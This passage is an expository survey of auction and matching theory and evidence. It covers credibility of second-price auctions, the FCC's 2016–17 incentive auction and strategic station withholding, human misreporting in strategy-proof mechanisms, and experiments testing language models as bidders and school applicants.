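The first step helps bidders work out which of the many possible packages are worth a bid. But Levin and Skrzypacz (2014), in *Are Dynamic Vickrey Auctions Practical?*, found that the format has a wide range of equilibria, including some in which bidding is far from truthful. Bidders may ask for more or less than they want, or bid to hurt a rival.

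In a Vickrey auction of two identical licences, a bidder can hurt a rival at no cost to herself. If Fay raises her bid for both from 20 to 23, the licences still go one to each bidder and she still pays 1, but Emil's payment rises from 8 to 11. In theory, Fay has no reason to do this because she gains nothing from it. But a telephone company may well want a competitor to have less money left for building its network. The early rounds can also help it judge how far it can raise such a bid without winning the extra licence.

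### When bidders can't check the auctioneer

Online advertising was the largest trial of the second-price rule. When someone opens a web page, an exchange can auction the advertising space before the page loads. Milgrom recalls that second-price auctions were once the most common way to do this, because they are efficient and make honest bidding a dominant strategy. But exchanges began to abandon the rule in the late 2010s, and Google moved its exchange to first-price auctions in 2019. Advertisers who win now pay what they bid, so they have to work out how far below their true value to bid.

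One reason was that websites had begun to collect offers from several exchanges at once. Suppose one exchange has bids of 90 and 70, and another has bids of 80 and 75. Under the second-price rule, the first offers the website 70 and the second offers 75. The website takes the higher offer, so the space goes to the advertiser who values it at 80, although another values it at 90. Each exchange runs a second-price auction, but the combined market does not, so the proof that advertisers do best by bidding honestly doesn't apply to it.

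The other reason was that bidders might not trust the seller. As Vickrey had warned, a seller can invent a bid just under the top one, and the winner of a sealed second-price auction has no way to tell. An advertiser that suspects this has a reason to bid less than its value, even though the theorem holds under the published rules.

Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li studied this problem in *Credible Auctions* (2020), where they call an auction credible if the auctioneer can't profit from breaking the rules in a way that no single bidder would notice. They proved that when bidders' values are independent, an auction that maximises the seller's expected revenue can't be sealed-bid, strategy-proof and credible all at once. Among these revenue-maximising auctions, the first-price auction is the only credible one with sealed bids. The winner pays its own bid, so the auctioneer can't invent a higher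 price. The ascending auction is the only one that is both credible and strategy-proof.

An auctioneer can also invent bids in an ascending auction, but he risks losing the sale. Suppose bidders' values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the seller has set the best minimum price of 50. Emil drops out at 70, leaving only Dora. The auctioneer knows that her value is between 70 and 100, and he can sell to her now for 70. If he pretends that someone else is still bidding and takes the price to 80, there is a one in three chance that she drops out. His expected revenue falls to about 53, so he does better to stop at 70.

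An exchange that has only a fraction of a second for each sale can hardly run an ascending auction between distant computers. Advertisers can rely on a second-price auction to be honest only as far as they trust the company running it. If they don't trust the exchange and can't inspect its records, it has to give up the dominant strategy to be credible. The theorem doesn't prove that this is why the exchanges switched, because competition between them also gave them a reason to.

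## The auction that bought back television spectrum in 2016 and 2017

Demand for mobile data grew rapidly after Apple introduced the iPhone in 2007, while more Americans watched television by cable, satellite or internet instead of through an aerial. Milgrom recalls that the FCC began looking for ways to move spectrum from television stations to phone companies. In 2012 Congress authorised it to buy broadcast rights from stations in one auction and sell the spectrum in another. The FCC ran this two-part "incentive auction" from March 2016 to March 2017. Milgrom led the design's advisory team, which included the economist Ilya Segal and the computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown.

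Advertising exchanges gave up the second-price rule partly because bidders could not check that the seller was following it. The FCC needed hundreds of station owners to take part voluntarily, and many of them knew little about auctions. The team therefore wanted rules that would let an owner see for herself that bidding honestly was safe.

### Fitting the stations into fewer channels

A phone company can use a television channel only if no station in the area is broadcasting on it, so each station's owner has a strong bargaining position. Suppose a phone company would pay 100 for a channel that two stations use, and each station is worth 20 to its owner. If one owner will sell for 20, the other can hold out for nearly 80. If both hold out for that much, the total price is almost 160 and the phone company won't buy.

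The 2012 law weakened this position, as Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and Segal (2017) explain in *Economics and computer science of a radio spectrum reallocation*. The law guaranteed each station a channel on which it could reach its viewers without interference, but not the channel it already had. If the two owners asked too much, the FCC could buy out a third station on another channel and move the first two there.

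Working out which stations can move to which channels is very hard. There were about 2,400 stations, and neighbouring stations interfere with each other if they share a channel. Each station can be drawn as a dot, with a line joining any two that can't share. Milgrom puts the number of lines in the North American network at about 130,000. Assigning channels to a set of stations then means colouring the dots, one colour per channel, so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. This is the graph-colouring problem, and the worst-case time for every known method grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Solving it shows only whether one particular set of stations fits, and finding the cheapest set to buy out is harder still.

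The FCC also didn't know how many channels to clear, because that depended on what owners would accept and what phone companies would pay.

A Vickrey auction was not feasible because its payments depend on finding the best assignment both with and without each station. Milgrom and Segal (2020) calculate in *Clock Auctions and Radio Spectrum Reallocation* that with 2,000 stations, a 1% error in the total value of one of those assignments would change a station's payment by 20 times the value of an average station.

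### A price that only falls

The FCC instead used a descending clock auction to buy out the stations. In a simplified form, it works like this:

1. The FCC chooses a number of channels to clear and makes every station a high opening offer. Stations that refuse stay on the air, and the FCC finds them places in the channels that will remain.
2. In each round the FCC lowers a base price. A station's own offer is the base price multiplied by a score, which the FCC has fixed in advance. The highest opening offer was $900 million.
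3. Before lowering a station's offer, a computer program checks whether the station would still fit in the remaining channels alongside all those that have already left the auction.
4. If the station fits, its owner can accept the lower offer and continue, or refuse it, leave the auction for good and keep broadcasting.
5. If the station doesn't fit, its offer freezes. Unless the target changes, the FCC will buy it at that price.
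6. When every station has either left or frozen, phone companies bid for the cleared spectrum in a rising auction. If they offer too little to cover the cost, the FCC clears fewer channels. Some frozen stations now fit again, and their offers start to fall once more.

Milgrom and Segal call this a deferred-acceptance clock auction. The FCC rejects offers permanently but accepts none until the end, as a hospital does in Gale and Shapley's procedure.

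Suppose Dora, Emil and Fay each own a station, worth 500 to Dora, 300 to Emil and 100 to Fay, and the remaining channels have room for only one of the stations. All three stations have the same score, and the offers start at 900 and fall. When they reach 500, Dora leaves the auction and her station takes the free channel. The other two stations no longer fit, so Emil and Fay each sell for 500. The FCC pays 1,000 in total, and the most valuable station stays on the air.

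### Why honesty is obviously best for the owner of one station

Honest bidding in this auction means accepting every offer above the station's value and leaving when the offer falls below it. In 2017 Shengwu Li defined a mechanism as obviously strategy-proof if, at any point where a participant could first depart from honest play, the worst result of staying honest is at least as good as the best result of departing.

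To prove that the clock auction passes, let *v* be the value of a station and *p* its current offer. An owner who sells gains the final price minus *v*, and an owner who keeps her station gains nothing. An honest owner never sells for less than *v*, so her worst result is 0. She can depart from honesty in only two ways:

- **She leaves although *p* is above *v*.** She keeps the station and gains 0.
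- **She stays although *p* is below *v*.** Offers never rise, so she will either sell at a loss or leave later and gain 0.

The best result of departing is therefore 0, which is no better than the worst result of honesty.

The sealed second-price auction fails this test, although honesty is a dominant strategy there too. Dora valued the painting in the earlier example at 90. If she bids 95, she gains 90 at best, when nobody else bids, while the worst result of an honest bid is a gain of 0. To see that 95 is no better than 90, she has to compare the two bids separately for each bid a rival might make.

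An owner in the clock auction needs to know only that her offer can't rise and that she can leave whenever it falls. She doesn't need to understand how the FCC sets prices or trust it to follow its own rule for lowering them.

The proof also holds when the software fails. The auction needed about 75,000 checks, and when the program ran out of time on one, the FCC treated the station as if it didn't fit. The station's price then froze at a higher level than necessary. This cost the FCC money but, unlike a computing failure in a Vickrey auction, gave nobody a reason to misreport.

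The theorem gives some protection against collusion. If a group agrees to bid dishonestly, the first member to do so can't gain by it, so the agreement can't make every member better off unless they share the proceeds. The group can profit this way because that member's dishonest bid may raise the price the others receive.

### Where the proof stops

An owner of two stations can profit by withholding one, without an agreement to share the proceeds. In an example from *Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction* (Doraszelski, Seim and colleagues, 2025), one owner holds the stations worth 300 and 100, as if Emil had bought Fay's before the auction. If Emil bids honestly, he sells both for 500 each and gains 600 in total. But he can refuse the opening offer of 900 for the station worth 300. That station takes the free channel, so the offers for Dora's station and his other one freeze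 immediately at 900. He gains 800 from selling just one station. The FCC still buys two stations, but it pays 1,800 instead of 1,000, and Dora's station, worth 500, goes off the air instead of the one worth 300.

Milgrom and Segal's theorem excludes this case by assuming that each bidder is "single-minded", which here means having just one station to sell.

The FCC also gave up obvious strategy-proofness deliberately, to make the auction cheaper. It wanted to clear only UHF channels, the upper part of the television band. But it let UHF stations take a smaller payment and move down to a VHF channel, and it bought out some VHF stations to make room for them. An owner then had more options than staying or leaving. Only 13% of bids to move to the higher VHF channels and 52% of bids to move to the lower ones succeeded, so an owner might gain by asking for a move before the current offers made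 it the best choice. Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and colleagues write in *Artificial Intelligence and Market Design* that no equilibrium strategy is known for this version of the auction.

### What the FCC bought and sold

The FCC began by trying to clear 21 channels and had to lower its target three times.

| Stage | Channels to clear | Stations' total price | Phone companies' offer |
|---|---|---|---|
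| 1 | 21 | $86.4 billion | $23.1 billion |
| 2 | 19 | $54.6 billion | $21.5 billion |
| 3 | 18 | $40.3 billion | $19.7 billion |
| 4 | 14 | $10.05 billion | $19.8 billion |

In the end 175 stations gave up their rights. Of these, 145 went off the air and 30 moved to a lower band. More than $7 billion of the proceeds went to the US Treasury. A commentary in Communications of the ACM counts the auction among the biggest successes of research that combines economics with computer science. Doraszelski and colleagues call it "a triumph of modern market design", although most of their paper is about a weakness in it.

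### How much owners of several stations could gain

Many owners were in Emil's position. Of the 1,670 UHF stations that Doraszelski and colleagues studied, 498 shared an owner with another station in the same local market. Most of these holdings had existed for years, but between 2011 and 2015 three private equity firms bought 48 stations for at least $380 million. One of the firms, NRJ, paid $245 million for 15 stations and later received $640 million for seven of them in the auction.

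The three firms sold only 19 of their stations in the auction, then sold another 26 at a loss soon afterwards. Doraszelski and colleagues think this fits a plan to hold stations back better than it fits simple speculation. The evidence is suggestive, but the FCC cleared a third fewer channels than it first intended, so it needed fewer stations than a speculator might have expected.

To estimate the effect on prices, they first valued each station both as a business, based on its cash flow, and for its licence and tower alone, and took the higher figure. They then simulated the auction with every station bidding honestly, and again with owners free to hold back stations within a local market.

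Holding stations back raised total payments by 13.5%, or about $330 million, when the target was 14 channels, and by 42.4%, or $6.7 billion, when it was 21. In one simulated case in Philadelphia, NRJ gave up a profit of $41 million on a small station and gained an extra $52 million on a larger one. Total payments in the city rose from $1.0 billion to $1.5 billion. Owners of single stations gained almost as much in percentage terms as the owners who held stations back, because they received the higher prices too. For a given target, mostly the same stations were sold whether or not owners held some back, so the main effect was to transfer money from taxpayers to station owners.

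The researchers also tested a simple fix that would require owners who held back one station to hold back any higher-scoring stations they owned in that market. Emil's strategy works best when he holds back a station with a low score and sells one with a high score, which this rule would prevent. In the simulations, the rule removed 71% of the extra cost with the lower target and 89% with the higher one.

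These estimates are rough. With 14 channels to clear, the model predicted that the FCC would pay $2.8 billion in total, but it paid $10.05 billion. Part of the gap arose because the model assumed that every eligible station would take part, when only 54% did. With the real participants, the prediction rose to $4.8 billion, and the increase from holding stations back was 9.8%. The model also left out owners who held back a station in one city to raise prices in a neighboring one. In a 2017 version of the paper, Doraszelski and colleagues had put the increase at between 7.0% and 20.7%, so the figure depends heavily on how they model the auction.

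The FCC later published the bids, so researchers could test whether stations had bid honestly. Among stations that Doraszelski and colleagues had valued as businesses, and whose owners had no other station, the price at which a station dropped out of the bidding rose roughly one for one with its estimated value. The theorem predicts this, but the test is weak because there were only 99 such stations, the estimates for individual stations were often far off, and the relationship did not hold for stations valued by their licence and tower alone.

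### Replaying the auction under other rules

The FCC has held only one auction of this kind, so nobody can compare it with similar auctions under different rules. Newman, Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and Segal (2020) built a simulator to make that comparison in *Incentive Auction Design Alternatives*. Three of the four had worked on the design they were judging.

The researchers draw a value for every station at random and run the auction under the FCC's rules. They then change one rule and run the auction again with the same values, so that a lucky draw can't make one rule look better than the other. They usually repeat this 50 times, and they judge each rule by what the FCC pays and by the total value of the stations that leave the air or change bands.

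The researchers used two models of what stations are worth, one from Doraszelski and colleagues and one they built from the published bids, which give upper and lower limits on many stations' values. In the second model, a station's value is the number of people it reaches multiplied by a random amount per person.

The researchers used only one model of behaviour, in which every station bids truthfully and short-sightedly, taking whichever current offer is worth most to it and ignoring any other stations its owner has. The theorem supports this assumption for single-station owners in a UHF-only auction, but not when stations can also move to VHF. However, the researchers knew of no more realistic rule that they could apply to every bidder.

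Leyton-Brown and his students spent years developing the program that checked whether stations fit, which combined eight algorithms. In simulations, replacing it with the best ready-made alternative raised both the average cost and the value of the lost stations by between 22% and 45%. The custom program did better in every simulation, under both models of station values.

Leaving out VHF stations raised costs by 23% under the values from Doraszelski and colleagues and by 32% under the values based on bids. It also raised the value lost by 5% and 12%, respectively. Including these stations therefore seems to have been worth the extra complexity, but only if owners bid straightforwardly when VHF stations are included, even though the theorem gives them no reason to in that version of the auction.

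The FCC based each station's score on both how many other stations it interfered with and how many people it reached. It expected stations with small audiences to accept less, so it offered them less, and a group of their owners objected strongly. With VHF stations included, giving every station the same score raised costs by nearly 50% under the values from Doraszelski and colleagues, but lowered them by 12% under the values based on bids. When only UHF stations took part, a score based on interference alone cost less than the FCC's score under both sets of values.

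The researchers were more confident about these offers in earlier work. *Assessing Economic Outcomes in Simulated Reverse Clock Auctions for Radio Spectrum* (2017) concluded that the FCC's scores significantly reduced costs, but warned that the result might not hold for other station values. The 2020 abstract still reported that population-based offers had lowered costs as intended. In the later chapter, Leyton-Brown and colleagues found no robust evidence of a benefit outside one of the four settings they tried.

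Starting with a target of 21 channels and lowering it to 14 cost 50% more than starting at 14 under one model of station values, and 19% more under the other. With only UHF stations, the difference was between 5% and 10%.

The extra cost arises because a station that leaves the auction can't come back. Suppose Dora's station is worth 90, Emil's 80 and Fay's 70. Emil can't share a channel with Dora or Fay, or use a channel next to Fay's. The FCC first tries to leave only one channel for television. Dora leaves the auction at 90 and takes that channel, so Emil no longer fits and his price freezes at 90. Fay leaves at 70 and shares Dora's channel. If phone companies won't cover the 90, the FCC gives television a second, neighbouring channel. But Fay is already back on the air, so there is still no room for Emil, and his price stays at 90. If the FCC had allowed two channels from the start, Emil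 would have left at 80 and Fay would have sold her less valuable station for 80.

Leyton-Brown and colleagues propose holding the phone companies' auction first and ending each stage of buying from stations as soon as its cost exceeds the phone companies' offers. In UHF-only simulations, this brought the average cost to within about 1% of the cost of an auction that started with the right target. In the real auction, the payments promised to frozen stations passed $50 billion in the first round of the first stage, more than twice what phone companies later offered, but the FCC continued that stage for a month.

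### Values can vary in a simulation more easily than behaviour

The result for the checking program probably depends least on how owners bid, because a better program finds room for stations that a worse one would buy out unnecessarily. The researchers tried a second set of station values and found that the result for population-based offers depends on what stations are worth. They had no second model of bidding, so they couldn't test the VHF result in the same way. Their simulations also couldn't show the cost of holding stations back, since no simulated owner did so. Doraszelski and colleagues found that cost by using the same station values and changing how owners bid.

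The same limit applies to newer work. *Beyond Revenue and Welfare* (2025) simulates Canada's auction of 3800 MHz spectrum, first with a model fitted to the actual bidding and then with a new rule that lets companies pay less for a licence if they promise wider coverage. By the paper's own account, its model leaves out some of the complexity of real bidding. Old bids can help estimate what the licences are worth to each company, but they can't show whether companies would promise more coverage than they meant to build, because the original auction gave them no chance to do so.

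## People who misreport when honesty is their best strategy

The simulations of the incentive auction assumed that every owner bid honestly. Economists have studied closely whether real people are honest in second-price auctions and deferred acceptance, and in both they found many who misreport and gain nothing by it.

John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin found in 1987 that laboratory subjects in sealed second-price auctions tended to bid more than the item was worth to them, and Kagel and Levin reported the same in 1993. The mistake is easy to make because the winner pays somebody else's bid. If Dora values the painting at 90 and bids 95, she is more likely to win, and the extra 5 seems to cost her nothing. She loses money only when the best rival bid falls between 90 and 95. If that rarely happens, she can overbid in many auctions without seeing a loss. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu,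 Shah and Parkes, 2026) reports that language models given the same task tend to bid too little.

### Medical students and psychologists

The people who run a real match don't know applicants' true preferences, so they usually can't tell a false list from a true one. Rees-Jones (2016), in *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, therefore surveyed 579 students at 23 American medical schools who had just submitted their rankings for the 2012 residency match. About 17% said their list was not their true order of preference, but only 5% gave strategy as the reason. Many of the others mentioned a partner or a location, which an economist would count as part of a person's true preferences. The 5% are the clearer cases of misunderstanding, although a survey can only identify people who know they misreported and are willing to admit it.

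Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018), in *An experimental investigation of preference misrepresentation in the residency match*, ran a simulated match in which the best list was known. The 1,714 participants had submitted their real lists for the 2017 match and were still waiting for the results. In the experiment, each competed with 49 simulated students for places at five imaginary residency programmes with ten places each. The best programme paid a $50 gift card, the others $25, $15, $10 and $7.50, and a student who matched nowhere got $5. The researchers said they would use the real match's standard algorithm, and every student had some chance at every programme. The best strategy was therefore to list all five programmes from highest to lowest payment.

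Yet 23.3% of the students submitted a different list. Most of them put the programmes in the wrong order, and the rest left some out. The students who misreported earned $18.20 on average, compared with $22.80 for honest students. Part of that gap comes from the imaginary test scores that the researchers assigned at random, since students with low scores earned less and also misreported more often. Students who admitted to misreporting in the real match were more likely to misreport in the experiment too (33.0% against 22.6%), so carelessness over a gift card probably doesn't explain all the misreporting.

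The Israeli match for graduate study in psychology, which began in 2014 and uses a form of deferred acceptance, offers direct evidence from a real market. Some programmes offer the same place with or without a scholarship. Applicants rank the two options separately, because someone may prefer programme A with funding to programme B, but prefer B to A without funding. Hardly anyone should prefer A without funding to A with it, because the scholarships are prestigious and come with no conditions. The organisers also keep applicants' rankings secret.

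In *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment*, Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer examined the 704 lists from 2014 and 2015 that included an unfunded place at a programme that also offered funded ones. In 137 of them (19.5%), the applicant had ranked the unfunded place above the funded one or left the funded one out. Every email and letter from the organisers had said that a false list could only hurt the person who submitted it. When the researchers telephoned applicants afterwards, they usually said that their chances of funding were slim or that they had hoped to improve their odds of admission. Roth titled a 2020 blog post about this work *incentive compatibility is not enough*.

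Those applicants seem to have applied a rule that is sensible in other markets, where listing an unattainable place first wastes the first choice. Another possibility is that some people hate being turned down by their first choice and list an easier one to avoid it. In that case the premise about what participants want fails, and the list may not be a mistake. To test this, Rees-Jones and Skowronek asked half of their students, just before they ranked the programmes, where they expected to match. If fear of disappointment drove the false lists, the reminder should have made a difference, but they detected none.

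### How much the mistakes cost

A false list does no harm if the applicant could never have got the place she misranked. Artemov, Che and He (2017) used this point to defend strategy-proof mechanisms in *Strategic 'Mistakes'*, drawing on 2007 applications to universities and colleges in Victoria, Australia. Many courses there had full-fee places at about 17,000 Australian dollars a year and otherwise identical subsidised places at about 7,000. Of the 2,915 applicants who listed a full-fee place on such a course, 1,009 left out the subsidised place although they had room for it. The researchers added the missing place to each of these lists and left the other lists unchanged. Only between 14 and 201 of the 1,009 would have got a different result, depending on how high they would have ranked the subsidised place.

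They also proved that if applicants in a large market make only mistakes that do them almost no harm, nearly everyone still gets the best place open to them, and the outcome is close to stable. This is reassuring if harmful mistakes are rare, but they are less rare in Hungary. Shorrer and Sóvágó (2023) found in *Dominated Choices in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment* that 11% of college applicants gave up a free chance of a tuition waiver. Between 12.3% and 18.7% of these choices changed the result, at an average cost of $6,600. The average across everyone who made the mistake was roughly $800 to $1,200.

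The newest figures come from a nationwide survey of Chilean applicants' true preferences, reported in *College Application Mistakes and the Design of Information Policies at Scale* (Larroucau, Rios and colleagues, 2026). Close to 40% had left their favourite programme off their list, and 11% of those applicants had a real chance of getting into it.

| Country | Mistake | How common | Share of mistakes that affected the applicant's prospects or result |
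|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Ranking a place without funding above the same place with it, or leaving the funded one out | 19.5% of relevant lists | 2–8% |
| Australia | Listing a full-fee place without the subsidised one | 35% of applicants who listed such a full-fee place | 1–20% |
| Hungary | Giving up a free chance of a tuition waiver | 11% of applicants | 12–19% |
| Chile | Leaving out the favourite programme | Close to 40% of applicants | 11% |

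Victoria and Chile limit the length of lists, so their systems are not fully strategy-proof, but applicants made these mistakes even when they had space left. In the first three countries, the researchers could count only one obvious kind of error. An Israeli applicant who ranked her second-favourite programme first would not appear in the table, so the true number of harmful mistakes is probably higher.

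People do seem to err more when errors do them less harm. In a later paper, *Dominated choices under deferred acceptance mechanism*, Shorrer and Sóvágó (2024) found that more Hungarian applicants gave up the waiver when it became harder to get. But applicants who leave out a place because they think it is out of reach can misjudge their chances, and in Chile many did. Pessimistic students left out programmes that would have admitted them, while optimistic ones listed no safe option and ended up without a place. An honest and complete list would have protected both groups, since students can write one without knowing their chances.

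Laboratory data from Shengwu Li allow a cleaner test because chance determined each subject's prospects. In each round, four subjects saw four cash prizes worth up to $1.25 and learned their own priority score, from 1 to 10. Each then ranked the prizes, and subjects received their highest-ranked remaining prize in order of score, highest first. Listing the prizes from largest to smallest was the best strategy, but 29.0% of the lists were in some other order. Hassidim and colleagues reanalysed these data and estimated that the same person was 37 percentage points more likely to misreport with the lowest score than with the highest. People therefore misreported more when they had less to lose, but a false list still cost them $0.21 on average, about a third of what subjects typically earned in a round.

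Even harmless mistakes cause problems for anyone who uses the lists as data. Roth and Peranson evaluated their new residency algorithm by running it on old lists. Artemov and colleagues warn that this method can mislead if people would have submitted different lists under the new rules. They acknowledge that the bias may be small for the residency match, because the redesign did not change which applicants the hospitals preferred.

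### Helping people see that honesty is safe

Li ran an experiment to test whether obviously strategy-proof mechanisms, such as the clock auction the FCC used to buy back television stations, reduce these mistakes, and found that they do. Subjects bid honestly more often in an ascending clock auction than in a sealed second-price auction, although the two give the same result when everyone is honest. Subjects also made fewer mistakes over the cash prizes when they took turns choosing from what was left than when they submitted a ranking.

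But a clock auction differs from a sealed one in several ways, and Li's comparison changed them all at once. In 2022 Yves Breitmoser and Sebastian Schweighofer-Kodritsch tested an intermediate version, in which subjects submitted a sealed bid and then watched a clock rise until it reached their bid and took them out of the auction. This auction is not obviously strategy-proof, because bidders still have to commit to a number beforehand. According to Zhang's summary in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026), watching the clock accounted for about half of the difference in honest bidding between the sealed auction and a clock auction in which bidders saw their rivals leave. Seeing rivals leave accounted for almost 40%. Deciding at each price whether to stay, which makes the clock auction obviously strategy-proof, accounted for the remaining 12%, an effect that was not statistically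 significant.

Zhang thinks that the clock helps because it leads people to compare each bid with the next one up. Suppose an item is worth $3.50 to you, bids are in whole dollars, and nobody wins if the top bids tie. You have to think through three cases to see that $4 is a better bid than $7 (the best rival bid is $4, $5 or $6), but only one to see that $4 is better than $5. If the best rival bid is $4, a bid of $5 wins at a loss and a bid of $4 doesn't win. A bidder who keeps making these small comparisons will arrive at $4 from any starting point. This is plausible, but Zhang has yet to run the experiment designed to test it, and the subjects who watched the clock may instead have learned from seeing how their bids turned out.

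The reason clock auctions help bidders matters for matching, because Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski proved that stable matching mechanisms cannot in general be obviously strategy-proof. The residency match therefore can't give applicants everything a clock auction gives bidders. But if half of the clock's benefit comes from presentation, better presentation might help applicants too.

Gonczarowski, Ori Heffetz and Clayton Thomas have proposed describing a mechanism to each participant as a menu. In the original market of Ada, Ben and Cleo, in which nobody is married, the usual description of deferred acceptance follows several rounds of applications and rejections, which makes it hard to see why Ben should be honest. A menu description starts with the other applicants' lists and the hospitals' rankings, which determine that Ben could get Lake or City but not Hill. The match then gives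 him whichever of the two he ranked higher. His own list does not affect the menu, so misstating which he prefers can only hurt him. In a second-price auction, the other bids set a price, and the bidder's menu is to take the item at that price or leave it.

In a laboratory test with a fourth colleague, they found that people could learn to work out the results of deferred acceptance without realising that honesty was their best strategy. Explaining strategy-proofness through menus taught the idea better than the other explanations they tried. The average effect on what people submitted was small, but those who understood the idea well were honest at very high rates.

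Ordinary advice may also help. In the medical students' experiment, those who had taken advice from the NRMP's website were 12 percentage points more likely to submit an honest list. Advice from fellow students made no difference once Rees-Jones and Skowronek controlled for other factors, and much of what students reported hearing was wrong. But students chose whether to read the website, so those who did may already have been more careful.

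A randomised trial in Chile provides stronger evidence. Larroucau and colleagues gave applicants personal web pages during the application period, and some of these pages showed their chances at each programme and their risk of getting no place. Among applicants whose first list would have left them without a place, this information raised the probability of getting one by 44%. The government extended the policy to the whole country in 2023, with similar results. Several of the researchers have worked with the ministry on its admissions system, and one founded a company with ministry contracts. The trial helped applicants by correcting their beliefs about their chances, even though strategy-proofness is supposed to make those beliefs irrelevant.

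### What changed for families in Boston

Since so many people misreport anyway, a designer might wonder what is gained by making honesty the best strategy. Boston's public schools are a useful case because the city switched from an assignment rule that could hurt families for reporting honestly to one that didn't.

Until 2005, each Boston school gave its places first to children who had listed it first, and considered second choices only if it had places left. These assignments were final. Suppose City, Lake and Hill are schools with one place each, Ada, Ben and Cleo are children with the same preferences as before, and the schools' priorities match the hospitals' rankings. If all three families are honest, Ada and Cleo apply to City, which takes Ada, and Ben gets Hill. Cleo has the highest priority at Hill, her second choice, but Ben already has the place, so she ends up at Lake, her last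 choice. If her parents had listed Hill first, she would have got it.

To know that, they would have had to guess that City was out of reach. Some Boston parents were good at this. One group in the west of the city met to share advice, such as listing a less popular school first or following a popular first choice with a safe second one. Families without such contacts could lose a place by telling the truth. The school superintendent, Thomas Payzant, recommended deferred acceptance partly because it would protect parents who did not strategise or did it badly. The School Committee adopted it in July 2005.

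Under the new rule, Cleo gets Hill with an honest list. The city could advise every family to list schools in the order they liked them, and the parents' group no longer had a strategy worth sharing. Rees-Jones and Skowronek point out that families who misunderstand the rule can still lose out to families who understand it. But a family can now protect itself by following the city's advice, without having to predict what anyone else will do.

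Boston did not expect everyone to be honest when it adopted deferred acceptance. A laboratory experiment by Yan Chen and Tayfun Sönmez helped persuade the city, according to work quoted in *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (Freer, Klein and Ortega, 2026). Between 55% and 72% of subjects in the experiment reported truthfully under deferred acceptance, and misreporting was much more common under the old Boston rule.

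A randomised trial in the US Army, which matches more than 14,000 officers a year to units, found a smaller improvement. *An Experimental Evaluation of Deferred Acceptance* (Davis, Greenberg and Jones, 2023) compared deferred acceptance with the usual process, in which managers decide, across more than 100 separate job markets. Deferred acceptance increased truthful reporting by 10% in the 2023 version, but many officers still misreported. In the revised version, which *Econometrica* published in March 2026, Davis and colleagues report that officers and units coordinated their rankings, although the theorem assumes that participants act alone. They report that this coordination limited the effect of deferred acceptance on how long officers stayed and how well they performed.

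Freer and colleagues ran the first laboratory test of school choice with parents as the subjects. They recruited 324 parents, put them in groups of 18 competing for 18 places at seven imaginary schools, and paid £55 to anyone who got their top choice. Although 88% of all subjects passed a quiz on the rules, only 26% of parents ranked the schools honestly under deferred acceptance. The rates were similar, at 29% and 23%, under two other rules that are not strategy-proof. Subjects with higher scores on a reasoning test were less likely to rank honestly, the reverse of what Rees-Jones and Skowronek had found among medical students.

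The rules did differ in the effect of a false list. Under deferred acceptance, no parent gained from misreporting, as the theorem guarantees, and most false lists did not change the parent's own result. Under the rival rules, false lists changed the result significantly more often, and more parents got a worse result by misreporting. Under one of these rules, which minimises the sum of the ranks parents give to their assigned schools, 6% of false lists also got the parent a better result.

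That same rule still gave parents better schools on average, with a mean rank of 2.35 on their list of seven, compared with 2.84 under deferred acceptance. But it ignores the schools' priorities, and half of the parents' imaginary children missed out on a school they preferred to their own while a child with lower priority got in.

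## Language models as bidders and applicants

The training text of language models includes much of the research on auctions and matching, which might make the models better than people at recognising when honesty is safe. Some are, but performance varies with the model and with how the instructions describe the rules.

Zhu and colleagues ran second-price auctions in which language models played all three bidders. Each bidder had a value drawn at random from $0 to $49 and wrote a short plan before it bid. The researchers used four smaller or older models, because stronger ones make too few mistakes to study. They also ran clock auctions, in which the price rose in steps of 50 cents.

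The same models then acted as applicants under deferred acceptance, with four applicants competing for four schools that had one place each. The researchers counted how many pairs of schools each applicant ranked in the wrong order.

| Model | Average bid minus value, sealed auction | Average bid minus value, clock | School pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.5 | −$0.1 | 5.8% |
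| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.6 | −$1.2 | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | −$3.3 | −$0.5 | 1.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.3 | −$0.3 | 2.6% |

All four models bid too little on average in the sealed auction, whereas people usually bid too much. Claude's overbids and underbids partly cancelled out in its average, but its typical bid was about $2 from its value, and some of the models' bids were $10 to $20 off. Every model bid closer to its value in the clock auction. In the human experiments, part of the clock's benefit came from seeing rivals leave, but these models improved without that information.

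The most common plan in the sealed auction was to bid slightly below value to keep a profit. One GPT-4o bidder with a value of $34 bid $33.90 for this reason. The plan makes sense in a first-price auction but can only hurt the bidder in a second-price one. GPT-4o seems to have used the same plan whatever the payment rule. It planned to bid below its value in 66% of first-price auctions, 68% of second-price auctions and 60% of third-price auctions, where the equilibrium is to bid above value.

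Stable matching can't in general be obviously strategy-proof, but it can be for certain patterns of school priorities. Zhu and colleagues used such a pattern, so they could also test a version that asked applicants one question at a time, such as whether a particular school was their favourite among those remaining. Claude made 16 mistakes in 194 decisions, Gemma made 3 in 210, and the other two models made none. These figures count single decisions rather than pairs of schools, so they don't show whether asking one question at a time worked better than asking for a full list.

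### Instructions that helped and instructions that hurt

Changing a market's format can be expensive, so the researchers also tried changing only the instructions. In the matching task, they added a short explanation of why an honest list is safe: "Rejections only redirect, never eliminate." The share of pairs in the wrong order fell from 4.2% to 0.2%. In the sealed auction, a similar note explaining that a bid determines whether you win, not what you pay, cut the average error from $3.20 to $1.95. Instructions that made the same point about payment and also set out the possible outcomes of a bid cut it to $1.29.

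The two auction results are less certain than the matching result. They fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance once the researchers adjust for having tested twenty different prompts. About 40% of the plans were also exact copies of another plan by the same model with the same value and instructions, so there was less independent evidence than there were auctions.

Other instructions made play worse:

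- **Planning ahead.** Asking applicants which school they would try next if their first choice rejected them raised ranking errors from 4.2% to 7.8%. Gemma's errors rose from 2.6% to 12.7%, while Claude and Gemini were hardly affected. Planning two steps ahead raised the average to 5.1%.
- **Thinking about rivals.** Asking what other applicants believed about them raised ranking errors to 9.1%. In the auction, asking what the other bidders would do raised the average error from $3.16 to $3.93.
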